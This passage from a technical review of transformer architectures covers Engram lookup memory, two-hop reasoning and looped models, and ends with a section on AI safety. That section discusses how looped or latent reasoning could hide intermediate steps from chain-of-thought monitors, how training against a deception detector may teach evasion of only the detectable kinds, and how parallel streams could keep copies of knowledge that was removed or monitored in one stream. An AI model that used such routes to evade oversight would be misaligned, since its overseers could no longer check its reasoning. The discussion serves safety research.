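The placement experiment is stronger evidence, because the team trained a new model for each position. They added a table of 1.6 billion parameters to a 12-layer model with 3 billion. A single module worked best at layer 2, where it lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770. Layer 1 was worse, probably because the gate had no context yet, and the benefit shrank at deeper layers. Splitting the table between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768. Early lookup is clearly more useful, but so is almost any information that arrives early, because more layers can use it, even if it replaces none of their work. Part of the drop from 1.808 may also come from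 the extra parameters.

When the team switched off the tables in the trained 27-billion-parameter model, its TriviaQA score fell to 29% of its normal value, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of normal. The model evidently stores many of its facts in the tables. Yet with the tables on, it scored only 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA than the baseline, so the baseline must store most of those facts in its experts. The team left out more complex tasks because a model trained with tables may malfunction without them, so the test gives little evidence about reasoning.

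In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test by removing a layer. Their variant of Engram computes its row numbers from the stream instead of the token IDs. They trained models with about 2 billion parameters on 35 billion tokens.

| Model | Layers | Average of five benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 24 | 51.5 | 24.4 |
| With Engram | 24 | 52.3 | 25.0 |
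| With Lngram | 24 | 52.9 | 26.2 |
| With Lngram | 23 | 52.1 | 23.0 |

The 23-layer model beat the 24-layer baseline on average despite having fewer parameters, though it did worse on MMLU and PIQA. The MMLU scores mean little, since guessing gives 25%. The bigger problem is that the comparison has no 23-layer model without Lngram, so we don't know how much removing a layer hurts performance on its own. Any improvement, such as better training data, might also let a model with one fewer layer beat the old one.

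So there is good evidence that lookup makes early layers resemble later ones, but not that this causes the gains in reasoning. Training models of several depths with and without Engram could help test this. If lookup replaces early layers, it should help shallow models most. Layer-skipping tests like those in DepthBench could show whether the later layers of the Engram models build more on one another's results.

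Lookup memory may not help with all kinds of reasoning either. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bi and colleagues in which this type of memory made the model better at some scientific reasoning problems and worse at others.

### A pathway without a memory

In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested Engram in a 24-layer model that generates each image token by token, as a 16 by 16 grid. Small patterns of tokens recur across many images, so a lookup table should have plenty to store.

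They tried seven ways of dividing a fixed number of parameters between the network and the tables. All seven produced worse images than the network alone, which scored 2.02 on FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). They then replaced the gate in one trained model with a fixed value. The scores below come from a smaller sample of images, so they aren't comparable with the 2.02.

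| Gate | FID |
|---|---|
| Closed (0) | 115.1 |
| Fixed at 0.10 | 4.49 |
| Learned | 4.89 |
| Fully open (1) | 6.53 |

A small constant gate did slightly better than the learned one, so learning when to use the table brought no benefit. The choice of rows also made little difference. When Wang and colleagues used tokens from another image for the lookup, the predictions changed by almost the same amount whether that image showed the same kind of object or a different one.

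Finally, they trained a new model whose table contained fixed random numbers. Its FID was 2.53, compared with 2.43 for the same model with a learned table. They conclude that Engram acts here as an extra pathway through the network rather than as a memory.

The results show that the learned contents contributed little. But it's misleading to attribute "most of the benefit" to the pathway, as the paper does, because the model without it produced better images. The trained model's collapse when the gate was closed shows only that it had come to depend on the pathway.

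A table of random numbers can still be useful, because each phrase gets its own fixed code, which the learned matrices that read the table can use to recognise which tokens came just before. Previous-token heads and Canon layers provide similar information, and Canon layers also helped when their weights were random and fixed. Engram might therefore save the model some of the work of joining neighbouring tokens, even without storing any facts about them.

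### Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a much larger language model that uses Engram. It has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram tables, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. The tables make up about 27% of the parameters that are idle when the model writes a token, close to the share that worked best in the small experiments. DeepSeek retired its previous flagship when it launched the model, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*.

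The new version also looks up four-token phrases and leaves out the short convolution, whose benefit didn't justify the added complexity. DeepSeek placed the modules at layers 2 and 15 of 40 to balance memory use during training. The model also has new attention layers and better data, so its benchmark scores don't show how much Engram contributed.

To see what the tables do in the finished model, Chen and colleagues set every row to zero. Accuracy on PopQA fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. The answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 14.4 points. The same change lowered PopQA accuracy by 12.9 points in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a similar lookup layer.

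A more delicate test shows that the stored contents matter. Compressing the tables to about one bit per number lowered PopQA accuracy by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects but only 1.5 points for the most popular quarter. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the model correctly named Anthony Burgess with the normal tables but named Ellen Gilchrist with the compressed ones. Compressing only the values caused nearly all of the loss, while using the compressed tables only to compute the gates caused none.

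The gates also behave more like a memory's gates than those in the image model do. In the question about *The Pianoplayers*, one gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of the rare title. Common phrases tend to get small gates in this model, but not in every Engram model. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) describes a small model, trained on 82 million tokens, whose gates were larger for common phrases, although Chen and colleagues note that this difference shrank during training. Giving the most frequent phrases their own rows didn't lower that model's loss.

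In language models, then, Engram does store and retrieve facts. How it improves reasoning is less certain, but the random-table test from image generation could help explain it. If a language model with a fixed random table kept its gain on BBH but lost its gain on TriviaQA, the improvement in reasoning would come from recognising recent phrases, not from the facts stored about them.

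## Two-step questions: facts found too late and looped layers

Engram can look up only phrases that appear in the text. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs a fact about Texas, but the text never mentions Texas. The model has to retrieve "Texas" from its weights before it can retrieve "Austin". Researchers call this a two-hop question and Texas the bridge entity.

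### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic drew an attribution graph for this kind of prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how the graph leads from Dallas to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "say a capital" together to "Austin". To check such links, the researchers replaced the internal values for Texas with those for California, and Anthropic reports that the model then answered "Sacramento". So the model used the intermediate result, at least for this prompt.

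Timing matters because each layer runs only once per token. Suppose a 12-layer model stores the capital of Texas only in the MLP of layer 6. If "Texas" is in the stream by layer 4, layer 6 can write "Austin". If "Texas" arrives at layer 8, layer 6 has already run, and the model gets the answer wrong. The same model would correctly complete "The capital of Texas is", because the text supplies "Texas" at the start.

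### Facts that arrive too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this failure in six Llama and Pythia models. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude guesses, they dropped questions that the model still answered correctly without "Imagine" or without "the performer of".

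For each model, they compared two sets of 172 to 656 two-hop questions. The model answered the questions in one set correctly. It failed on those in the other set, even though it gave both facts correctly when asked for them separately.

Using Patchscopes, they found the bridge entity at the end of the first part of the question ("Imagine") in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer usually became readable later, at the last token. They then tried to repair the failures with back-patching, which saves the stream at one position after a later layer, reruns the question, and inserts the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The early layers can then process a result that was originally computed too late for them to use.

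| Model | Layers | Bridge entity readable from layer (right answers) | Same (wrong answers) | Errors corrected, patching end of first part | Errors corrected, patching last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
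| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The timing alone is weak evidence, because the bridge entity appeared clearly later in wrong answers only in Llama 3 8B. In two other models, it appeared slightly earlier.

Back-patching supports the diagnosis better, but the percentages are upper limits. Biran and colleagues counted an error as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has about 500 pairs, so some right answers may come up by luck. Trying the same number of unrelated changes to the stream would show how many.

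The successful patches also suggest more than one fault. Those at the end of the first part mostly used vectors from low layers, which Biran and colleagues interpret as giving the model another chance to find the bridge entity. Those at the last token typically moved a vector from an upper layer to a much lower one, as we'd expect if the second fact was stored too early in the model.

### Do harder questions use more layers?

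If a model retrieves facts one after another, questions with more steps should rely more on later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping each layer $l$ and measuring its average effect $e_l$ on later layers at later tokens. They combined the effects into a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. In a four-layer model with effects of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 2. With the effects in the opposite order, it is 3. Csordás and colleagues used 20 questions for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions, and 20 for each difficulty level of a maths benchmark. The score didn't rise with the number of steps or the difficulty level.

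They also replaced the residual stream at a single token with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to find the layer at which the model stops using that token. In an arithmetic example, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the numbers until about halfway through its layers, and it didn't seem to handle later operations in later layers. They took this as a sign that the model doesn't build one result on another.

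That conclusion goes too far, because changing the intermediate result in the Dallas experiment changed the answer. The measurements themselves are compatible with the two-hop findings. Biran and colleagues selected questions whose separate facts the model could supply, while Csordás and colleagues sampled questions at random. A model that can't answer a four-step question may never carry out four steps. A second lookup may also barely change the average, since even a one-fact question uses early MLPs at the subject and later attention heads at the last token. Together, the results suggest that models can fit two steps into one pass but don't use more of their layers when a question needs more steps.

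### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once before it produces a token. If $F$ stands for the whole stack of layers and $h^{(0)}$ for the embedding, each pass starts from the result of the last one:

$$h^{(t)} = F(h^{(t-1)})$$

In the 12-layer example, "Texas" arrives at layer 8 in the first pass. In the second pass it reaches layer 6, and that layer can then write "Austin". The loop does automatically what back-patching does by hand. To do the same, a standard model with 24 separate layers would have to store the fact about Texas a second time, somewhere above layer 8.

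This diagnosis didn't inspire the design, though. The Universal Transformer, the first looped transformer, dates from 2018, six years before *Hopping Too Late*.

Some looped models don't send results from later layers back to earlier ones. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, distinguish two orders for repeating layers. With three layers and two passes, a model loop runs layers 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and a layer loop runs 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Only the model loop returns the output of layer 3 to layer 1. A layer loop can help with a two-hop question if one layer happens to store both facts, but it can't bring "Texas" from layer 8 back to layer 6.

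Looped models are also hard to compare fairly with standard ones. Two passes take twice the compute of one, so Gao and colleagues argue that a model with 2.6 billion parameters and four passes should be compared with a standard model of about 10.4 billion. But the looped model then has far fewer parameters for storing facts.

Mixture-of-experts models can avoid this problem, because extra experts add parameters without adding compute per token. In an example from *SMELT* (2026), a 12-layer model runs its middle six layers twice, for 18 layers of computation. Shortening the vectors from 1,280 to 1,056 entries brings the compute back to within 4% of the original, and extra experts replace the parameters that this removes.

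### Tests on small models

Csordás and colleagues compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, a mixture-of-experts version of the Universal Transformer. They trained both from scratch on generated maths problems, with 244 million parameters each. The models learned to predict every token in one version of the experiment, as language models usually do, and only the answers in the other. The table shows accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training.

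| Model | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Judging by four examples, MoEUT used more of its layers than the standard transformer in both versions. But with the usual kind of training it was less accurate, so using more layers wasn't enough to make it more accurate. Unlike Llama, the standard transformers trained this way also used more layers for later steps. The flat depth scores may therefore come from how language models are trained as well as from their architecture.

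In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested storing facts separately from combining them. Models of 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping. Looping did help with nested arithmetic, where the model had to give the final result without writing any intermediate ones. All the designs in this table use equal compute.

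| Design | Accuracy, 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, 2 passes | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, 4 passes | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, 6 passes | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |

The three-layer model did much better on the longest problems, even though it had a quarter of the layers. Looped models also learned three-hop questions about invented people from fewer examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights leaves fewer possible solutions to search through during training. A rule learned for one step is available for the next, whereas a standard model has to learn it again in another layer. This explanation is closely related to the problem of facts being found too late, but it concerns learning as well as timing.

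Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism most directly in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* They examined a model by Kohli and colleagues that runs the same four layers six times. It learned invented facts that link one entity to another. Each question gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model must name the entity at the end of the chain. Probes could read the intermediate entities from the residual stream in the right order.

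Massoli and colleagues then changed the stream at a single position in chains of ten steps. They replaced the part that identified the current entity with the same part from another chain, which had the same remaining relations. The model switched to the other chain's answer in 79% to 99% of cases. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity by a different relation, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases. These results show that later passes use the entity that earlier passes found.

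They also found that looped models retrieve single facts relatively early. Half of the information that was readable at the end had appeared by 23% to 65% of the way through the computation, compared with 81% to 99% in models with the same number of separate layers. That should leave more of the computation for a second step.

But the evidence comes from small models and invented facts, and the chain model has a vocabulary of only 217 tokens. Returning a result to the first layer also may not be enough. Massoli and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hengyu Fu and colleagues in which a bridge entity was readable but was not in the form the next pass needed.

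### Looped layers with extra memory

Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, tested loops on ordinary text. Their group, from the Lamarr Institute, Fraunhofer IAIS and the University of Bonn, let each layer of a 12-layer model repeat up to three, five or seven times. After repetition $t$, the layer computes a stopping probability $p_t$, and its output is an average of all the repetitions with weights

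$$w_t = p_t\prod_{i=1}^{t-1}(1-p_i)$$

With stopping probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for example, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

Some models also had memory banks, which are learned keys and values that a layer can search using attention. In these models, each layer had 1,024 of its own and could use another 512 shared by all layers. The team trained every model on 14 billion tokens. The table compares models with up to three repetitions to 36-layer models with about the same compute.

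| Model | Parameters (millions) | Maths, bits per byte (lower is better) | Common-sense accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 200 | 2.163 | 47.7% |
| 12 looped layers | 200 | 1.687 | 50.1% |
| 36 layers | 332 | 1.801 | 52.3% |
| 12 looped layers with memory | 210 | 1.616 | 51.1% |
| 36 wider layers | 480 | 1.761 | 53.5% |

The looped models predicted maths answers better, and the 36-layer models did better on common sense, which depends more on stored knowledge. Allowing seven repetitions instead of three improved the maths result only to 1.659. The maths column measures how much probability the models gave to the correct answers, not how many problems they could solve.

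These are layer loops, so they can't have improved maths by sending late results back to earlier layers. The shared memory bank comes closer to fixing that fault, because any layer can retrieve a fact from it, however late the model identifies the bridge entity. Later layers did tend to use their own memory more than early ones did. Running the questions from *Hopping Too Late* on models with and without the shared bank would show whether it helps with a late second step.

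### Looped models at larger scale

Zhu and colleagues also trained two looped language models, Ouro 1.4B and Ouro 2.6B, on 7.7 trillion tokens, with up to four passes through the layers for most of the training. On the reasoning test BBH, the larger model scored 80.5 and the standard Qwen3-8B scored 77.7. On the knowledge test MMLU, they scored 74.6 and 76.6 respectively. With four passes, Ouro 2.6B uses about as much compute per token as a 10-billion-parameter model, and its training data differed from Qwen3-8B's. The comparison therefore shows that looping can save memory, but not that it makes better use of compute.

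More passes don't simply add more steps of reasoning. The smaller Ouro model scored 41.2 on MMLU with one pass, 60.4 with two, 66.7 with three and 67.5 with four. With eight passes, more than it had used in most of its training, its score fell to 64.5.

Gao and colleagues report that their Loopie model, with 20 billion parameters and two passes through each layer, substantially outperforms a standard model with 30 billion parameters. They trained both models for the same amount of time on the same hardware. Loopie does about 42% more arithmetic, but its lower memory use lets the hardware run more efficiently.

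Their comparison of loop types is more relevant to the diagnosis. In a 6-billion-parameter version, the model loop was slightly ahead at first, but the layer loop overtook it after about 1.2 trillion tokens. If sending late facts back to early layers were the main benefit, the model loop should have stayed ahead.

*Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (Bai, Qin and colleagues at Meituan, 2026) reports the best-matched large comparison, with both total parameters and compute kept equal. The looped models run the first and last few layers once and a middle block twice, with extra experts to replace the parameters that sharing saves. After a trillion training tokens, a looped model of 69 billion parameters beat its baseline by an average of 1.16 percentage points on four benchmarks. A 51-billion-parameter looped model with a different kind of attention beat its baseline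 by 2.29 points.

Looping may not account for all of that, because Bai and colleagues also added a learned gate between passes and a direct connection from the first layers to the last. In smaller tests with the same amount of computation, more chances to send a result back through the layers didn't make up for having fewer separate layers. Two passes through a seven-layer block gave a loss of 1.560, compared with 1.568 for seven passes through a two-layer block.

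Restoring the parameters lost by sharing layers seems important. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) compared much smaller models at equal compute, without adding experts to replace those parameters. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models improved most with scale, followed by looped mixture-of-experts models, standard dense models and looped dense models.

Returning results to earlier layers probably helps small models follow chains of facts. None of the larger comparisons shows that it caused the gains they report, and the success of layer loops suggests another cause. Meituan's matched pairs of models would allow a good test. Researchers could collect questions for which both models can supply each fact separately, then ask the two-hop versions. If looping fixes the problem of facts found too late, the looped model should answer more of these questions correctly,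 and back-patching should correct fewer of its remaining errors than of the baseline's.

### Writing the intermediate step down

A standard model can also return a result to its first layer by writing it out. Once the model has written "Dallas is in Texas", the token "Texas" enters at the first layer, and layer 6 can use it to retrieve "Austin". Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than back-patching when the goal is only to get correct answers.

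Csordás and colleagues point out another advantage of writing out intermediate steps. Choosing a definite token removes noise from the intermediate result, and training can teach the model which steps to write. But each token takes a full pass through the model and carries only what a word can express, whereas a loop passes on the whole vector at every position.

In principle, loops can also combine steps in parallel. Zhu and colleagues proved that an idealised looped transformer can test whether two points in a network of facts are connected, and that the number of passes it needs grows with the logarithm of the distance between them. It joins single links into paths of two, then four, then eight, whereas a written chain that adds one link at a time needs eight steps to go as far. The proof assumes that attention can run in both directions and that the vectors have twice as many entries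 as the network has points, so it doesn't directly apply to language models.

A model can both loop its layers and write out its reasoning. A version of the larger Ouro model trained to write out its reasoning solved 3% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition with one pass per token, 52% with two, 70% with three and 65% with four. The one-pass result probably understates what written reasoning can do without looping, because this model learned to finish its computation in later passes.

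*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) trained Ouro further by rewarding its intermediate passes as well as its answers. Ouro then solved 26.7% of the problems in the 2026 competition, compared with 3.3% for Qwen3-4B, a standard model trained with a different reward method. Ouro also used considerably more compute for each token it wrote. A fairer comparison would train both models the same way and let the standard one use the extra compute to write more tokens.

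## Consequences for AI safety

Many researchers study how transformers work internally to make AI safer. If their findings also help engineers build more capable models, publishing them could do harm as well as good. Architectures based on these findings may also make models harder to inspect.

### The dispute over publishing

The April 2023 LessWrong forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* considers whether interpretability findings could advance AI capabilities faster than they help alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. An insight could improve a model directly or inspire a later design, and tools that reveal what a network has learned could let engineers test changes faster. The post identifies only two capability papers with interpretability as a core motivation, both citing the work on induction heads. It attributes most progress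 to high-level ideas and trial and error.

They didn't find the lack of gains very reassuring, since it might only mean that the field was immature. A tool good enough to help with alignment would probably also help to improve models. They recommended showing the riskiest findings to a small, trusted group first and publishing the rest widely.

Some participants wanted more secrecy. In the discussion below the post, James Payor argued that capability research uses up the slack that interpretability gives researchers, because once people understand a network better, someone uses that knowledge to build a larger or more complicated one. Nate Soares, who commented by invitation, favoured a large community that shares its findings internally and promises not to use them to advance capabilities.

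Others thought secrecy would do more damage than publishing. Neel Nanda argued that choosing the right research matters more than deciding what to publish, and that the field needs academics who will build on open work. One commenter pointed out that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so publishing should help interpretability more. Another, 1a3orn, compared interpretability tools to other software, which improves through thousands of small contributions. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models.

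*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a later forum post, uses H3 as a test case and points out that the papers on H3 and its successor Hyena both credit the research on induction heads. A co-author of the 2023 post replied that, as far as they knew, no such advance had contributed to state-of-the-art models. After Mamba appeared, the same co-author wrote that this defence had become substantially weaker, though they still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit.

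*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists faster progress in AI capabilities among the field's possible harms. Barez and colleagues oppose restricting interpretability research because openness lets outsiders check results and find failures. But they are addressing the worry that attackers will misuse the methods, not the worry that AI will advance too quickly.

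### What the architecture papers cite

These ideas now reach some of the best models. Kimi K3 uses attention residuals and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses Engram, and the papers that introduced these designs cite observations about the inside of transformers as part of their motivation. OpenAI's model card cites the StreamingLLM paper for the learned sink term in gpt-oss.

However, several of these observations came from people trying to make models more efficient. Xiao's team found attention sinks while trying to save memory, and Gromov's team found by deleting layers that the late ones have little effect. Model designers would have learned of both findings even if safety researchers had kept their own work secret.

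Induction heads are a better example for the argument in favour of secrecy, because Anthropic's circuit research influenced H3 and, through it, the short convolutions in Mamba. But *Primer* had already reported nearly the same convolution, found by automated search. A citation can show that a finding influenced a design, but not how much later the design would have appeared without it.

The gains, such as the 1.25-fold compute saving for Block AttnRes, have also been modest, and published observations account for only part of them. So far, the evidence favours the view that the effect is small. But several harmless publications are only weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, because a few findings probably have most of the impact, as the 2023 post points out.

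Architecture papers can't show whether publishing interpretability research helps safety more than it speeds up AI, because they report only the effect on capabilities. In the comments on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one participant argued that papers using interpretability to improve capabilities far outnumber those using it for alignment. Others offered counterexamples, including fact editing based on causal tracing. The first participant recommended studying models' values, where findings should be harder to turn into general improvements. The architecture papers support this advice, since the designers drew on general descriptions of heads and layers, not on research into deception or goals.

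Developers can also use interpretability to change a model during training. In *intentional design* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire set out a plan to guide what models learn as they train. The 2023 post had warned that if developers train against a tool that detects deception, a model may learn to avoid only the kinds of deception that the tool can find.

### Tools that assume a single stream

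If Payor's argument is right, better architectures will probably be harder to understand. The new residual connections do complicate some tools, mainly those that treat the residual stream as a plain sum.

Edge patching, a form of path patching, shows why. To change what layer $j$ receives from layer $i$, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses

$$\text{patched input}_j = \text{input}_j - \text{output}_i + \text{corrupted output}_i$$

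The method works because layer $j$'s input contains layer $i$'s output with a weight of exactly 1. It works in both transformers and Mamba because both add every layer's output to one stream.

With hyper-connections, the output of sublayer $i$ reaches sublayer $j$ with the weight

$$c_{ij} = r_j^{\top} M_{j-1}\cdots M_{i+1}\,w_i$$

which combines the write weights $w_i$, the mixing matrices $M$ in between and the read weights $r_j$. Suppose a model has two streams, write weights of 0.5 and 1.5, and read weights of 0.2 and 0.8. One sublayer in between moves a tenth of each stream into the other. The weight is then 1.24, so an output of (0, 2) arrives as (0, 2.48). Subtracting (0, 2) would leave (0, 0.48) behind.

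Multiplying both terms by $c_{ij}$ fixes this, but the researcher has to record the weights at every token. The patch can also change the weights, so the researcher must decide whether to hold them fixed.

Attention residuals have a similar complication. In the earlier example, sublayer 3 gave 89% of its weight to sublayer 1. If we remove that source, the softmax redistributes that 89% among the remaining sources, so the experiment measures the combined effect of losing sublayer 1 and strengthening the others.

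| Tool | Use with a single stream | Complication in the new designs |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Decodes the stream after any layer | Parallel streams need combining first, and full AttnRes has no running stream to decode |
| Layer skipping | Leaves the rest of the sum unchanged | Read, write and mixing weights may change in later sublayers |
| Attribution graphs | Follow features through the stream | The graph must include the new weights, and doesn't explain them if it holds them fixed |
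| Linear probes | Read a property from the stream | The researcher must choose one stream or join them all |
| Attention maps | Show which tokens a head attends to | None |

Researchers can therefore adapt most of these tools, although a tool built for one design may not work on another. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), for example, uses an "unravelled" view of a network as many separate paths from input to output. Networks with hyper-connections still have these paths, but the strength of each can vary with the text.

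Some new components make inspection easier. Kerce and Fox (2026) point out in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* that gates like the Qwen team's show directly which heads are active at each position.

### What parallel streams carry

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested how a model divides information between parallel streams. They knew of no publicly available mHC model, so they trained and released one with 781 million parameters and four streams.

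They first ran the model normally and saved its streams and mixing weights. Then they set two streams to zero at one layer, kept the mixing weights fixed, and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from the originals. The measure was KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Finally, they restored one of the two streams and calculated

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL with one stream restored}}{\text{KL with both at zero}}$$

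If removing both streams gives a divergence of 2.0 and restoring one reduces it to 0.4, the recovery is 80%. The table gives averages over all layers for three of the six pairs.

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the lower-numbered stream | Recovery from restoring the higher-numbered stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |

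In the middle layers, CKA sorted the streams into two groups with similar contents, but Peng and colleagues found that similar streams could still differ in importance. Streams 0 and 2 can largely replace each other, whereas stream 3 does more to restore the predictions than stream 1. The difference between streams 0 and 1 is larger still. An inspector therefore can't rely on similarity to decide which streams to ignore.

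The overlap could be a problem for safety work. If someone removes dangerous knowledge from one stream, or monitors only that stream, another may still carry a copy. This experiment doesn't show how often that happens, because it removed whole streams rather than particular facts. The model also passed the team's knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so the team had to measure changes in its predictions as a whole.

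### Reasoning that never becomes text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several laboratories, warned that new architectures could make models' reasoning harder to monitor. When a problem is long, a standard transformer often has to write down intermediate results, which people or other models can check for signs of harmful plans. A model that reasons in looped or other latent states could pass those results on as vectors without writing them down.

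A 12-layer model that runs its layers four times does 48 layers of computation before each token, the same as a standard 48-layer model, so looping doesn't necessarily hide more steps than adding layers does. The looped model may use those steps better, as small looped models did on nested arithmetic. But a model would be much harder to monitor if it could add passes without limit on hard problems, or feed its final vector back as input instead of writing a token.

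Designs that make better use of ordinary layers raise a milder form of the same concern. If later layers can build more on earlier ones, a model may need to write down fewer intermediate results. Researchers could test this by training matched models with and without attention residuals, then measuring how much text each needs to write to solve the same problems.

Researchers can sometimes read reasoning that a model doesn't write out. Massoli's team followed the intermediate entities in a small looped model, but they knew which entities to look for. When the reasoning is written out, a reader can notice a plan that nobody thought to train a probe for.

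### Architectures built for inspection

Another approach is to design models that are easier to understand. In the 2023 debate, Stephen Casper observed that such designs usually make models less capable, which he considered a reason to publish the designs.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025) have most of their weights set to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and the circuits are small. OpenAI reported that greater sparsity made models less capable. Larger models eased the trade-off, but it remained difficult to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

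The Dual-Stream Transformer adds attention outputs only to a token stream, which starts as the embedding, and MLP outputs only to a context stream, which starts at zero. Both kinds of sublayer can read the sum of the two streams. Kerce and Fox also limit how heads combine information when they copy it. In their recommended version, each matrix that mixes heads has one number per pair of heads, or 36 for six heads, compared with about 266,000 in an ordinary matrix of the same width.

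They trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters on school teaching materials.

| Mixing between heads | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | |
| One number per pair of heads in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| None in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in attention or MLPs | 2.62 | 7.9% |

These figures understate the total increase in loss, because even the unrestricted model has two streams. In a separate comparison with a different vocabulary and less training, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or 3.5%. Together, the split and the recommended mixing would raise the loss by roughly 6%. This increase of 0.15 would raise perplexity by about 16%. It is several times the reduction in loss from Block AttnRes in the Kimi Team's tests, although the models and data are very different.

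Deleting the token stream raised the loss by 36%, while deleting the context stream raised it by 9.5%. The streams clearly have different functions, but that difference doesn't show that a person can understand either one.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured more directly how well neurons can be understood. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each token, which pushes neurons to specialise. To score a neuron, they had a language model describe the texts that activated it most, then judge from that description alone whether the neuron would respond to new examples.

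The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, where guessing would score 0.5. An ordinary model with the same loss scored 0.605, and an ordinary model with equally wide MLPs scored 0.667. For 14 of 15 additional prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the probability the model gave to its chosen token, and the median was 12.

The sparse model matched the ordinary one's loss only because its MLPs were eight times as wide, giving them about 21 million weights instead of 2.6 million. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the extra width may be manageable at scale, since cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight requires MLPs only about 2.3 times as wide. But that estimate compares sparse models with each other. They also note that mixture-of-experts models already add width without a proportional rise in compute.

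The sparse model can immediately be used to test interpretability tools, because researchers know exactly which neurons produced each MLP output. Korznikov and colleagues compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild an MLP's output from the output itself, without its input. They matched each neuron's true output vector to the closest one the tool had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for transcoders and 0.465 for sparse autoencoders. These results support using transcoders in attribution graphs, although transcoders recovered the true units only approximately, even in this small model.
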